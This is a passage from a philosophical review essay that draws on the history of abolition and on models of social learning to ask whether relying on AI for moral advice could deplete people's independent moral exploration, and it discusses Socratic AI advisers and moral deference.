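Schliesser complains that MacAskill's history of abolition singles out Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, John Brown or Abraham Lincoln. Louverture and Dessalines led the revolution that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and destroyed the richest slave economy in the Americas. Brown tried to start a slave revolt in Virginia in 1859, and Lincoln was president during the war that ended American slavery. Schliesser says MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to a change in morals and says little about revolution, war or payments to slaveowners, although Parliament paid British owners £20 million.

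MacAskill anticipated part of this complaint. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he acknowledges that a full history would cover countless acts of resistance by the enslaved. But he wants to know why abolition succeeded when it did. Enslaved people had resisted in earlier slave societies too, so he thinks we need to explain why some of the people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

It's true that something that was always there can't by itself explain a change. But resistance may still have been necessary, and it wasn't constant. No earlier revolt had achieved what the one in Saint-Domingue did. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work, and fires spread across the sugar estates. Militiamen and courts killed hundreds of people in reprisal. Parliament voted to end slavery less than two years later.

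The views of the enslaved also cast doubt on the first premise of the argument about AI, that reform began with minorities who rejected the consensus. The enslaved were never part of that consensus. The historian Christopher Brown told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a poll of enslaved Africans in the Americas would surely have found them calling their treatment a violation of their rights. Some would have meant natural or God-given rights, and others their rights as subjects of the King of Kongo. In Jamaica, where roughly nine in ten people were enslaved in the late eighteenth century, Lay's opinion of slaveholders may have been the ordinary one, and may look like minority dissent only because most of the people who held it had no means of recording it.

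However, people can hate their own enslavement without objecting to slavery itself. Brown describes West African princes who had traded slaves, became captives themselves, crossed the Atlantic, and returned to slave trading as soon as they got home. Muslim reformers in the region tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians but did not condemn slavery in general. The view that nobody should be a slave was rarer than the view that "I and my family should not be slaves", and dissenters like Lay may have done more to spread the universal view than the narrower one.

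### How opposing slavery became useful

Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why a British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s rather than earlier. A lack of the idea that slavery was wrong can't explain the timing, because Roman lawyers had already described slavery as contrary to nature, and European thinkers had discussed natural rights for centuries without campaigning for enslaved Africans. Brown thinks people very often know that something is wrong and keep doing it. For example, he eats a lot of meat and says he can't defend it.

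In Brown's account, the American Revolution changed this by making slavery useful in an argument about something else:

1. American colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes began to appeal to natural rights. An appeal to British rights didn't help them, because under the British constitution Parliament was sovereign.
2. Quakers, above all Anthony Benezet, asked about the natural rights of the enslaved.
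3. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves. The colonists answered that British merchants had brought the slaves.
4. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as somebody's fault. Until then, most people had regarded it as the way of the world.
5. If supporting slavery reflected badly on a person or a country, opposing it reflected well. Britons could point to American slaveholding as proof that Britain deserved to rule.

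Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, adds that almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered to him at least as much as abolition. Benezet is the one exception he allows. Quakers wanted to recover the distinctive character of their sect, and the young Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think these other purposes made them insincere.

If this is right, abolition depended on a quarrel that might not have happened or might have gone differently. Brown consistently says that abolition wasn't inevitable, but he is less consistent about how likely it was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given the world of the eighteenth, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says he isn't claiming that abolition was unlikely. His main evidence is that the slave trade was flourishing when the campaign against it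 began, and that he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery.

In the podcast's notes, 80,000 Hours adds that if abolition had been inevitable, it would expect history to contain several independent abolition movements, and there was only one. This suggests that abolition was not inevitable, but a mass campaign may have needed cheap print and an elected parliament, which few earlier societies had. After 1815, Britain used its navy and diplomats to make other countries give up the slave trade, so nobody can know which of them would have done so on their own. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding without the Revolution.

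Contingency has mixed implications for the argument about AI. The case against slavery was available for centuries before it had much effect, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of original moral thinkers. But if the outcome depended on small things, it could also have depended on a few people. Brown believes that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but it would have been a different one.

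### Liberal values without moral insight

Huemer argued that societies have moved towards liberal values because a small number of less biased people keep noticing moral truths. Several philosophers think other causes can explain the same trend.

Jeroen Hopster points out that the changes were not independent. Campaigners copied each other, as when American feminists took up the arguments and methods of abolitionists. Countries also copied or coerced each other, and Britain's suppression of the slave trade is a clear example. In a world connected by trade and shared experiences, such as the two world wars, we would expect values to converge. According to Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Hopster thinks it is partly an accident that they converged on liberal ones.

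Cofnas disagrees that the trend toward liberalism was an accident. He begins with one anthropological theory, that a dominant male ruled each early human band until the others joined forces and overthrew him. Farming later brought back hierarchy, now with armies to defend it. But most people at the bottom of a hierarchy dislike how those at the top treat them, and they often push back when they can. As societies become safer and richer, their members also find it easier to feel for strangers and harder to tolerate violence, which makes them more liberal still. Self-interest and empathy would have had these effects whether or not liberalism was true, so Cofnas concludes that the trend is no evidence of moral insight.

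The part about self-interest fits the history of slavery well, but it can't explain all moral reform. As Cofnas acknowledges, concern for animal welfare has grown in much of the world, even though animals can't organise to demand better treatment. He explains this by empathy, but admits that this part of his theory is difficult to test directly.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's history but not all the conclusions Cofnas draws from it. That history undermines Huemer's argument if moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers, following Thomas Hobbes, think moral truths are truths about which rules it is rational for people to adopt, given their own long-term ends. On that theory, people discover what morality requires by pursuing their interests intelligently. The enslaved are obviously better off free. Arvan thinks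 oppressors also do better in the long run under liberal rules, because the people they oppress eventually make oppression harm the oppressors more than it benefits them.

The claim about oppressors is the weak point. A planter who died rich in 1780 didn't live to suffer any long-run harm from slavery, and slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies where most masters benefited from it. Arvan could reply that liberal rules are in the interest of the class or the society, even when they aren't in the interest of each member, but he would then have to explain why it is rational for an individual planter to care about that collective interest.

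Both theories imply that a woman doesn't have to be unusually reflective to object to a law that lets her husband take her wages, but that changing the law requires enough allies and power. For the argument about AI, this agreement matters more than which theory is right.

### Whether movements need someone to start them

Defenders of the dissenters reply that someone has to start a collective struggle. Someone has to propose a boycott, and the twelve men who founded the abolition society in 1787 did so before there was a mass movement to join. In her interview with Cushing, Anderson concedes much of this, saying that Quakers, evangelicals and Enlightenment thinkers began a whole new way of thinking about how people should treat one another. But she adds that the famous theorists of equality were mostly giving rigorous form to ideas that were already popular.

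She also told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that one or two people's dislike of slavery doesn't show that it is wrong, whereas organised opposition by hundreds of thousands is very strong evidence that it is. Defenders of independent dissent could fairly object that by this standard Lay had almost no evidence on his side in 1738. Anderson's best answer is that he had plenty if we count the opposition of enslaved people.

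A stronger reply from critics of the dissenters is that people willing to go first were never very scarce. Quakers in both Pennsylvania and Barbados spoke out against slaveholding. In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population and did much the same work as poor white people, the dissenters eventually prevailed. In Barbados, whose whole economy rested on slavery, others quickly shut them down, according to Brown's interview with 80,000 Hours. Because the two groups shared a faith, the comparison suggests that conditions decided which dissenters succeeded, though it is only one comparison and the communities differed in other ways.

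The people who go first are still needed. When the quarrel with America made slavery a useful subject, Benezet was ready with pamphlets and a network of correspondents, and without someone like him the opportunity might have passed. But his main contribution was publicising a case that others had already made. A society might therefore need stubborn organisers more than original moral thinkers, and the second premise of the argument about AI is only about the thinkers.

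The British campaign is also a difficult case for Anderson. Tam objects that enslaved people did not take part in it directly or as equals. Most of those who signed petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons speaking for others, and Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Tam also doubts that biased moral judgement was the obstacle, since many Britons arguably already knew that slavery was wrong. She thinks they went along with it because they believed that being a loyal Briton meant supporting the trade, and that abolitionists won them over by arguing that the trade disgraced the nation.

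Her objection applies better to the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 than to the end of slavery itself. Even in the earlier campaign, Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been slaves, published books against the trade and lobbied in London. By 1833 Parliament also had the Jamaican revolt to consider. Tam is still right that the campaign of 1787 to 1807 consisted mainly of free people changing each other's minds, which neither solitary insight nor resistance by the oppressed describes very well.

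### Reasoning among people who disagree

Wark (2024), in *Echo Chambers and Moral Progress*, draws on both sides, arguing that moral reasoning matters because it is often the best way to improve moral judgements on purpose, but that it works well only among people who disagree.

Wark's reason for the second thesis comes from psychology. People reasoning alone mostly look for arguments that support what they already think, and they stop once they find some that seem good enough. Opponents challenge the weak arguments that like-minded friends let pass, so people who have to answer an opponent can become fairly reliable judges of an argument. The disputants also have to take each other seriously, since merely knowing that opponents exist isn't enough. Most meat-eaters have come across vegans, but few have changed their minds about factory farming. This is why Wark worries about echo chambers,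 groups whose members learn to dismiss outsiders as not worth hearing.

The Quaker meetings partly support his view. Leading Quakers could dismiss Lay as a crank and disown him, but it was harder to dismiss Woolman, a respected member who visited them at home and argued patiently. But Anderson's point about power applies here too, because slaveholders could ignore most of their critics without much consequence, especially the people they enslaved. Sometimes powerful people take an opponent seriously only after a strike or boycott forces them to.

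If Anderson and Wark are broadly right, the main danger from AI is a loss of open conflict and participation, and a loss of solitary thought would matter less. A nurse might think her hospital's night shifts are unfair to staff with children and ask a chatbot, which explains the manager's difficulties and helps her write a tactful request for different hours. She may reason carefully, and she may get the hours. But she hasn't told the six colleagues who have the same problem, so none of them discovers, as the women in Ithaca did, that others share it. Her manager could also ask a chatbot whether the rota is fair and get excellent objections to it, but only the nurses can refuse to work the shifts.

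The same chatbot could help the nurse find the relevant law, draft a petition and plan a meeting. So whether AI advice reduces conflict depends partly on whether people use it to prepare for arguments with others or to avoid them. Researchers would need to find out whether people who consult chatbots complain, argue and organise less than they otherwise would. Counting the hours people spend thinking alone wouldn't show this. Zheng, Law and colleagues found that frequent askers also seek moral advice from many other sources. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether any of those sources disagree with them.

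In 2014 Anderson suggested that search engines randomly include some political sources far from those a user normally reads. A chatbot could do something similar by adding an unpopular moral view to its answers. On Wark's account this would help only if the view were taken seriously by the user, who can easily close the window on a chatbot that has nothing at stake.

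## The view that consulting AI depletes moral exploration

Moral exploration could become rarer even if nobody discouraged it. Working out a moral question takes time and can end friendships, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds. Each person who asks one may be acting sensibly, but if almost everyone does so, few people are left to discover anything the chatbot couldn't already have told them. Several mathematical models of learning support this worry. In these models, easily obtained answers can leave a whole population no better informed than before, and sometimes less informed. None of the models is specifically about moral dissent, and some of their assumptions are hard to defend when applied to ethics.

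### Rogers' paradox

Individual learning means finding something out for oneself, and social learning means copying it from others, which takes less effort and risk. A rat that tries every new food will sometimes eat poison, while one that copies its elders avoids most of the poison but never learns about the new foods. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a species that can copy does not necessarily do better overall than one that can't.

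The anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined an animal called the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. A snerdwump does best when its behaviour suits the current environment. Some snerdwumps study the environment, which takes effort but always leads them to the right behaviour. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes little or no effort. Natural selection favours whichever kind is doing better.

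1. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has recently studied the environment. They get almost the same information without paying for it, so they do better than the learners and become more common.
2. As copying spreads, more and more copiers copy other copiers. Their information gets older, and more of it is out of date.
3. Copying stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels out the saving. Copiers then do exactly as well as learners.
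4. Learners do as well as they ever did, because their success doesn't depend on what the others are doing. If copiers do no better than learners, the average is the same as it was before anyone copied.

Suppose that studying the environment uses up 30 per cent of the benefit of getting the answer right, copying uses up none of it, and each generation has a 5 per cent chance of a disturbance. Rogers' formulas then give a population in which 88 per cent copy and 12 per cent learn. About 87 per cent of the animals behave correctly, compared with 100 per cent in a population made up entirely of learners, but average fitness is the same because the effort saved by copying offsets the lost accuracy.

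In ethics they wouldn't balance, because the people harmed by a mistaken moral view gain nothing from the effort others have saved. A society that cared about moral progress would look at the 87 per cent rather than the unchanged average.

### An AI that learns from the people who ask it

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI to this kind of model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People survive a step with probability 0.93 if they have the right behaviour and 0.85 if they don't. Attempts to learn alone succeed with probability 0.66, which a penalty for learning reduces by 5 per cent, to 0.627. Multiplying this by the survival rate of 0.93 gives 0.58, the paper's measure of how well a population of individual learners understands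 its world.

Collins and colleagues then let people ask an AI without penalty. At the end of each step the AI adjusts to match the population, so if 58 per cent of people have the right behaviour, it gives the right answer 58 per cent of the time. After 200,000 steps the average was still 0.58. Making the AI more reliable than copying another person, or giving it a smaller penalty, did not raise the average. Neither did withdrawing the AI whenever a person had a better chance of learning alone, although people then used it much less.

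The average can't rise much above 0.58 because the AI can only pass on what people have already found out. If asking did better than learning alone, more people would ask, fewer would bring in new information, and the advantage would disappear. The average doesn't stay below 0.58 either, because when too many people ask, the AI's answers get worse and those who still learn alone survive more often. Newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning, so individual learning spreads again and restores the average. On the paper's formulas, asking is slightly the worse choice when the average is 0.58, since it succeeds 58 per cent of the time and learning alone succeeds 62.7 per cent.

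Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, models more closely how chatbots are made. In this model, people either find out a fact themselves or ask the AI, then write down what they believe, and the next AI learns from what they wrote. At first everyone benefits, because most people are still finding things out and the AI is accurate. As reliance spreads, more of what people write comes from the AI, and the average payoff falls back to its starting level. If finding out uses up 30 per cent of an answer's value, people prefer to ask as long as the AI is right more than 70 per cent of the time, so they keep switching to it until its accuracy falls to 70 per cent. The AI therefore ends up less reliable when facts are harder to find out.

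If each fact has a 5 per cent chance of changing between one AI and the next, 12 per cent of people must keep finding things out to hold the AI at that level. This assumes that the AI gives each answer as often as the answer appears in its training text. If it always gives the majority answer, the figure rises to 32 per cent, because the AI keeps giving an outdated answer until the new one has a majority. This difference could matter a good deal in ethics, because new moral views nearly always start out in a minority.

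The strict paradox, in which nobody gains, also depends on learning alone being equally hard for everyone. When Le instead deducted between nothing and 60 per cent of an answer's value for finding it out, depending on the person, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the AI to 0.84 with it. The people who gained were those who would have found it hardest to learn alone. In both papers, the average can also rise if people check the AI's answers before adopting them. In the simulations of Collins and colleagues, an AI that learns well directly from the world also raises the average.

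An experiment by Le gives some support to the idea that AI systems trained on each other's output preserve outdated answers. Le invented 2,000 people, gave each a home city, and trained a series of small language models on sentences about where they lived. Each model got 30 per cent of its text from the current facts and the rest from the previous model. When 40 per cent of the people moved to another city between one model and the next, these models named a former city for 21 per cent of the people. Models trained only on current facts did so for at most 3 per cent. The experiment had no human users, so it doesn't test whether people stop finding things out when they can ask an AI.

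### How reliance could make people worse informed

In Rogers' paradox, copying eventually leaves a population's average performance unchanged, but the average can fall if the AI people copy is slow to update. Collins and colleagues found that an AI that rarely learned from the population lowered the population's understanding, and lowered it further when the world was changing quickly. This happened even though people in that simulation could notice a bad answer and fall back on their own learning.

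Frequent updating carries a different risk. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. They found that when the AI updates faster than a certain speed, no range of training-data weights reliably improves learning across different environments. They also found that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one thing. If these results carry over to ethics, frequent updating is probably the greater danger, since companies release new models every few months and moral opinion usually takes decades to change.

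People might also lose the ability to learn for themselves. To model this, Collins and colleagues assumed that each use of the AI cuts a person's chance of learning successfully on their own by 10 per cent. One use lowers it from 0.627 to 0.56, and ten uses lower it to 0.627 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.22. The population settled at a lower level of understanding than it reached without this loss of skill. When people could also learn from other people, which carried a larger penalty in the model but no loss of skill, they came to prefer this and average understanding stayed high. In another run, a population that had fallen to the lower level gave up the AI and recovered.

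Other assumptions rule out a recovery. In the model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a better AI leads people to delegate more, delegation erodes their abilities, and a population whose abilities fall to zero never regains them. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can feed so many predators that both populations crash. If people can regain a lost habit of moral reflection, reliance on AI might only slow moral progress, whereas a permanent loss could end it. The models can't settle whether the loss is permanent, because their rates of loss are assumed rather than measured. The 10 per cent figure seems especially high for moral judgement, since it implies that someone who asked a chatbot about ten dilemmas would lose about two-thirds of her ability to think through the eleventh.

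### Lock-in through double counting

People in the models above go back to learning for themselves when asking serves them badly, but Qiu and colleagues describe a population that never notices anything is wrong. They formalize their account of the feedback loop between people and AI in a model with a threshold for lock-in.

Everyone in the model is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, a person makes a new, imprecise but unbiased measurement. She also hears the AI's estimate and how confident the AI is in it, and combines this with her own measurements. The AI does the same with everybody's estimates. People don't talk to each other.

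The weight λ₁ measures how much the AI trusts each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ measures how much each person trusts the AI's confidence. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means dividing it by ten.

If a person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she counts her own earlier opinion twice, because the estimate already includes it. The AI then learns from her new, overconfident estimate and repeats it to everyone, and they all count it again.

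If there are N agents, including the AI, then N − 1 people hear its estimate. On each trip round the loop, the AI's confidence goes out to all of them with weight λ₂ and comes back from all of them with weight λ₁, so this borrowed confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When that product is less than 1, borrowed confidence dies away and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. When it is greater than 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no influence, and the population settles permanently on a wrong value.

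With 101 agents (100 people and one AI), both weights only have to be above 0.1 to cross the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both are 0.2, each trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by four, and five trips multiply it by about a thousand. Each person's own measurements would still lead her to the truth if she relied on them alone, but she now gives them almost no weight.

Qiu and colleagues point out that lock-in isn't certain for a chatbot with millions of users, even though the formula seems to imply that it is. People tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

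The paper doesn't discuss two further reasons for caution. First, a "wrong" value in the model is any value that isn't exactly right. When an AI combines the measurements of a hundred people, their independent errors largely cancel out, so the population could lock in an estimate very close to the truth. Second, the general theorem also applies to groups without an AI. By the same arithmetic, 101 people who all listened to one another would lock in once each of them gave the others' confidence a weight above 0.01. The Quakers of Pennsylvania surely trusted each other more than that, and they still changed their minds about slavery, so real people must have some protection that the model leaves out. They may discount an opinion they have heard many times before, or meet someone like Lay, who gave the opinion of his respectable neighbours almost no weight.

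Qiu and colleagues also ran a text-based simulation. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, play both 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum and an authority whom these people consulted. The supposedly expert authority got its views from the group. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

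After 200 rounds, the group's opinions on every topic had converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the group began in two opposed camps, with an average near the middle, and finished almost unanimous at around 0.9.

The instructions to the simulated people probably explain part of this. The researchers told them that the authority had expertise, required them to take a clear stance, and forbade them to say that the issue was complex. People who can't remain undecided will tend to end up at one end or the other. They also received no new evidence during the 200 rounds, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so nothing could have changed their minds back. The simulation shows that language models can reach a consensus by talking to each other under these conditions. Evidence about real users has to come from other sources, such as the paper's own analysis of WildChat,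 a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Old errors and new circumstances

Rogers warned that his model is "probably a poor guide" to social behaviour, because the success of a social act usually depends on what other people do. A household that gives up slave-grown sugar achieves almost nothing unless many others do the same, though a few hundred thousand households together can frighten a planter. Collins and colleagues urge caution about their own assumption that there is a single best understanding of the world for everyone to share. A moral realist could accept this assumption for ethics. An anti-realist would have to replace the correct answer with something else, such as the view a society would hold if it were better informed.

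Neither paper discusses moral views, so applying them to ethics is an extrapolation. Something in ethics has to correspond to the models' changing environment, and the closest match is new circumstances. Industrial farming hardly existed before the twentieth century, so someone who now copies a much older view about eating meat may be copying the answer to a different question.

Slavery doesn't fit this pattern. If it was wrong in 1738, it was also wrong in 1638, and slaveholders were repeating an old mistake that each generation had copied from the last. We can represent an old error in Le's model by starting everyone out wrong and assuming that the right answer never changes and copying is perfect. If 10 per cent of people discover the truth themselves in each generation of AI, the AI gives the right answer 65 per cent of the time after ten generations. If only 1 per cent do, it gives the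 right answer about 10 per cent of the time, so losing most of the explorers slows the correction a great deal but doesn't stop it.

If the AI always states the majority view, however, the 10 per cent who know better stay at 10 per cent, because everyone who asks gets the old answer and writes it down for the next AI to learn. The error could last indefinitely, even if new people keep recognising it. The conclusion that reliance on AI slows moral progress therefore follows fairly easily from these models, but the stronger conclusion, that it could stop progress indefinitely, requires an AI that keeps minority views out of its answers.

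Rogers' model also leaves out the possibility that people improve on what they copy. His snerdwumps either copy or start from nothing, so copied information can only decay. Moral reformers often copied first and then went further. Clarkson took his facts from Benezet, and in Huemer's account each generation of dissenters starts from the norm the previous one established. If people use AI advice as a starting point, copying might save explorers time without replacing them.

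### What counts as a moral observation

A private observation is harder to define in ethics than in a model where people measure a quantity. The closest thing to a measurement is probably Lay's experience in Barbados, where he saw first-hand what slavery did to people and judged it for himself.

Such judgements are less independent than the measurements in Qiu and colleagues' model. People who grow up in a slave society learn many of the same excuses, so their errors tend to point in the same direction and don't cancel out. Even a thinker as independent as Condorcet shared the common fear that freed people would take revenge. An AI could combine a million such judgements and still be badly wrong. Locking in an early consensus would therefore be more dangerous in ethics than in the model, where a large group's early consensus is likely to be nearly right.

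On the other hand, some people can make moral observations far more easily than others. Enslaved people didn't have to look for evidence of what slavery was like. In Le's version where finding things out is harder for some people than for others, those who find it easiest keep doing so after the AI arrives. By analogy, chatbots are unlikely to stop people from gaining moral knowledge firsthand, because the victims of a practice will still know what it does to them. The danger is that other people, like the Philadelphia shopkeeper, will stop asking them about it.

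### Who pays for exploration

One encouraging feature of Rogers' paradox is that reliance on copying limits itself. Copiers with outdated information do badly, so people who learn for themselves become more common again. Collins and colleagues get the same effect by giving people with the right behaviour a better chance of survival.

Nothing rewards a correct moral view in this way. If a planter asked an adviser whether he might keep slaves, and was told that he might, the people he enslaved would have suffered for the mistake, not him. He also couldn't easily have checked the answer before adopting it, since his crops would have grown just as well whether it was right or wrong. The share of people who work out moral questions for themselves could therefore keep falling well past the point where a snerdwump would have gone back to studying its environment. The table uses Le's formula to show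 how this would affect the AI's accuracy, assuming perfect copying and a 5 per cent chance that the right answer changes between one AI and the next.

| Share of people who find out for themselves | How often the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 12% | 70% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

In Le's model, people stop switching to the AI at 12 per cent because switching after that would leave them worse off. But someone who asks an AI for moral advice may never find out that it has left her worse off.

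Moral explorers also suffer for discoveries that mainly benefit others. A snerdwump that studies its environment keeps the benefit for itself, but Sandiford had a nervous breakdown and Lay lost his membership of the Quakers, and they would never meet most of the people who stood to gain. If people explored only when it left them better off, there would be fewer moral explorers than Rogers' model predicts, even without AI.

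Economists have modelled a similar problem with ordinary knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a person who makes the effort to learn about her own situation also adds a little to what her community knows. Personalised AI advice can be good enough that she stops making the effort, and the community loses her contribution. Past a certain level of accuracy, the advice can cause society's general knowledge to eventually disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that more accurate advice can leave people worse off overall.

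Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a related result for work that people do in pairs. Each partner can make an effort, use an AI or do nothing, and they share the benefit. The AI trains on its own output, so each person who uses it saves some effort but makes the AI slightly worse for everyone else. If people would have done the work without AI, and the AI deteriorates enough that some of them still do it themselves, everyone ends up worse off than if the AI had never existed. In the paper's illustrative example, half the population relies on AI and the average payoff falls by a tenth. Habit makes this worse, since people who get used to AI for routine tasks may go on to use it where it does harm.

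However, Baumann and colleagues also find that AI makes people better off when they use it for tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Many people rarely examine the moral views they grew up with, and a conversation with a chatbot may lead them to reflect when they otherwise wouldn't have.

Easy answers might not have tempted Lay either. He had already accepted ridicule and disownment, so saving a few hours of thought would hardly have mattered to him. Models in which people weigh effort against benefits describe someone like him poorly. AI advice is most likely to divert people who have real doubts but would pursue them only if nothing easier were available. Nobody knows how many reformers started out this way, but Woolman may have been one. He might have welcomed an adviser who told him that his unease over the bill of sale was natural and that he had done nothing unusual.

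### When copying does no harm

In these models, copying does no harm if moral truth doesn't change, a society has already found the truth on the question, and the copies are accurate. For example, a child who learns from a chatbot that slavery is wrong doesn't need to work that out independently.

Copying is rarely perfect, though, and Le shows that with imperfect copying some people must keep learning for themselves, even in a world that never changes. Suppose that each round of copying has a 5 per cent chance of losing the right answer, and that learning for oneself still uses up 30 per cent of the answer's value. By Le's formula, the population settles with about 10 per cent of people learning for themselves, just to replace the answers lost in copying. Mill's Christians, who copied the words of their creed accurately but lost most of the meaning, may be an example of such a loss in ethics.

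A society would also have to know which of its moral questions it has answered correctly. Williams's argument from history suggests societies are bad at this. In 1730, many respectable Philadelphians would have said the question of slavery was settled.

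## The view that consulting AI can leave moral exploration intact or widen it

People can ask a chatbot to find flaws in their reasoning, or use it to rehearse an argument they are afraid to have at home. Models like Rogers' leave out these uses because they represent consulting an AI as copying its answer. If most people used AI in these ways, premise 3 would be false, because they would reason for themselves as much as before and perhaps more. Defenders of this view cite both advisers that developers could build and what existing AI models can do.

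### Advisers that ask questions

In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant", an AI that questions users about their moral views and gives no verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe its five tasks in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024). It supplies relevant facts, shows users where they use a moral term loosely, points out contradictions, looks for biases, and helps users carry out their decisions by describing what others did in similar situations. Its typical questions include "What makes you think that?" and "What about this other reason?"

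If the Philadelphia shopkeeper told such an assistant that the town's slaves were well treated, it could ask how she knew, whether any of them had told her so, and whether she would accept being a slave herself if she were treated well. These questions might lead her to talk to the slaves themselves, whose opinions hardly appeared in print.

Lara and Deckers were responding to two other proposals. Some writers propose an AI that makes people's moral decisions for them, on the grounds that it would be neither selfish nor tired. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) objects that its users would be passive and that their reasons for behaving well would always come from outside themselves. Others propose an AI that takes a user's own values and works out what they recommend. Landes and colleagues object that it would never lead users to question those values. For example,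 a planter who ranked property and public order above everything else would get advice based on that ranking.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that a Socratic assistant could be completely open about values, since something must determine which questions it asks. If it asked the shopkeeper how her neighbours would manage without their slaves, it would push her towards the consensus without giving a verdict, and she might find this harder to notice than plain advice. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, suggest using several AI interlocutors instead of one. Users could then compare the AIs' questions and notice a slant more easily, though somebody would still have to choose the AIs.

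People may also prefer verdicts to questions. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that moral reflection is tiring and sometimes infuriating, and that people expect artificial assistants to make choices easier. An AI that asks questions has to seem worth answering, but users who think it is very wise may just look for the verdict hidden in its questions. For example, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" reveals which answer the questioner favours.

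Current models can at least play a Socratic questioner. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, play four characters: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor, and a "virtue exemplar" that blended the other three. The models responded to six dilemmas, including one about an employee who has discovered fraud and fears losing his job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Socratic character had the highest average across six qualities, at 5.95, compared with 5.64 for the exemplar and 4.02 for the counsellor. But it was strong on some qualities and weak on others, and when the researchers penalised unevenness, the exemplar scored 5.36 and the Socratic character 4.60.

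This is weak evidence that Socratic advisers help people. One of the six qualities was declining to impose values, so the scale favoured advisers that ask questions. The principal researcher alone rated about 80 per cent of the conversations, and no real users took part.

### Deferring to a better judge

Landes and colleagues distinguish "authority machines", whose advice users are meant to follow, from the "inspiration machines" they would like developers to build. They illustrate the difference with someone who notices that it is raining and can either tell a friend or point at the window. The friend learns the same fact either way, but she sees it for herself only if the person points. An inspiration machine can even state a moral opinion, as long as users treat it as something to test.

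Their case draws on a philosophical dispute about moral deference. Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who accepts on authority that stealing from a friend is wrong, without understanding why, is badly prepared for a new kind of case. Iskra Fileva adds that people who defer are free-riding, because everyone has a duty to contribute to the community's effort to work out what is right. Roger Crisp and Robert Howell argue, much as Mill did, that moral character needs practice.

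The Israeli philosopher David Enoch disagrees in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), arguing that people who don't know whether an act would wrong someone, but know a more reliable judge than themselves, should sometimes do what that judge advises. If they insist on working it out alone, they expose others to a greater risk of being wronged for the sake of their own moral achievement. On this argument, a planter who knew that John Woolman was the better judge should have freed his slaves on Woolman's word, even without understanding why, because they would have been just as free.

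On Hills's view, a chatbot that gives correct verdicts without conveying the reasons leaves its users worse equipped for the next problem. On Enoch's, users should sometimes defer to it, provided it is more reliable than they are. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the planter could have freed his slaves first and worked out the reasons afterwards.

Enoch's condition is hardest to meet where the consensus is wrong. A planter in the 1730s who asked his neighbours for a reliable moral judge would probably have been directed to a slaveholding elder. Even when deference protects the victims of a practice, it gives a society no new moral views. Hills's objection therefore matters more for moral exploration, which deals largely with new cases.

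### How well current models reason about ethics

Chatbots may already meet Enoch's condition on many ordinary questions. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who leads a laboratory that tests the moral reasoning of language models, judges that the best models are probably better at such reasoning than the median human.

In one of his group's tests, models had to pick out the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short written cases. When the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail, the models still picked out mostly the same facts.

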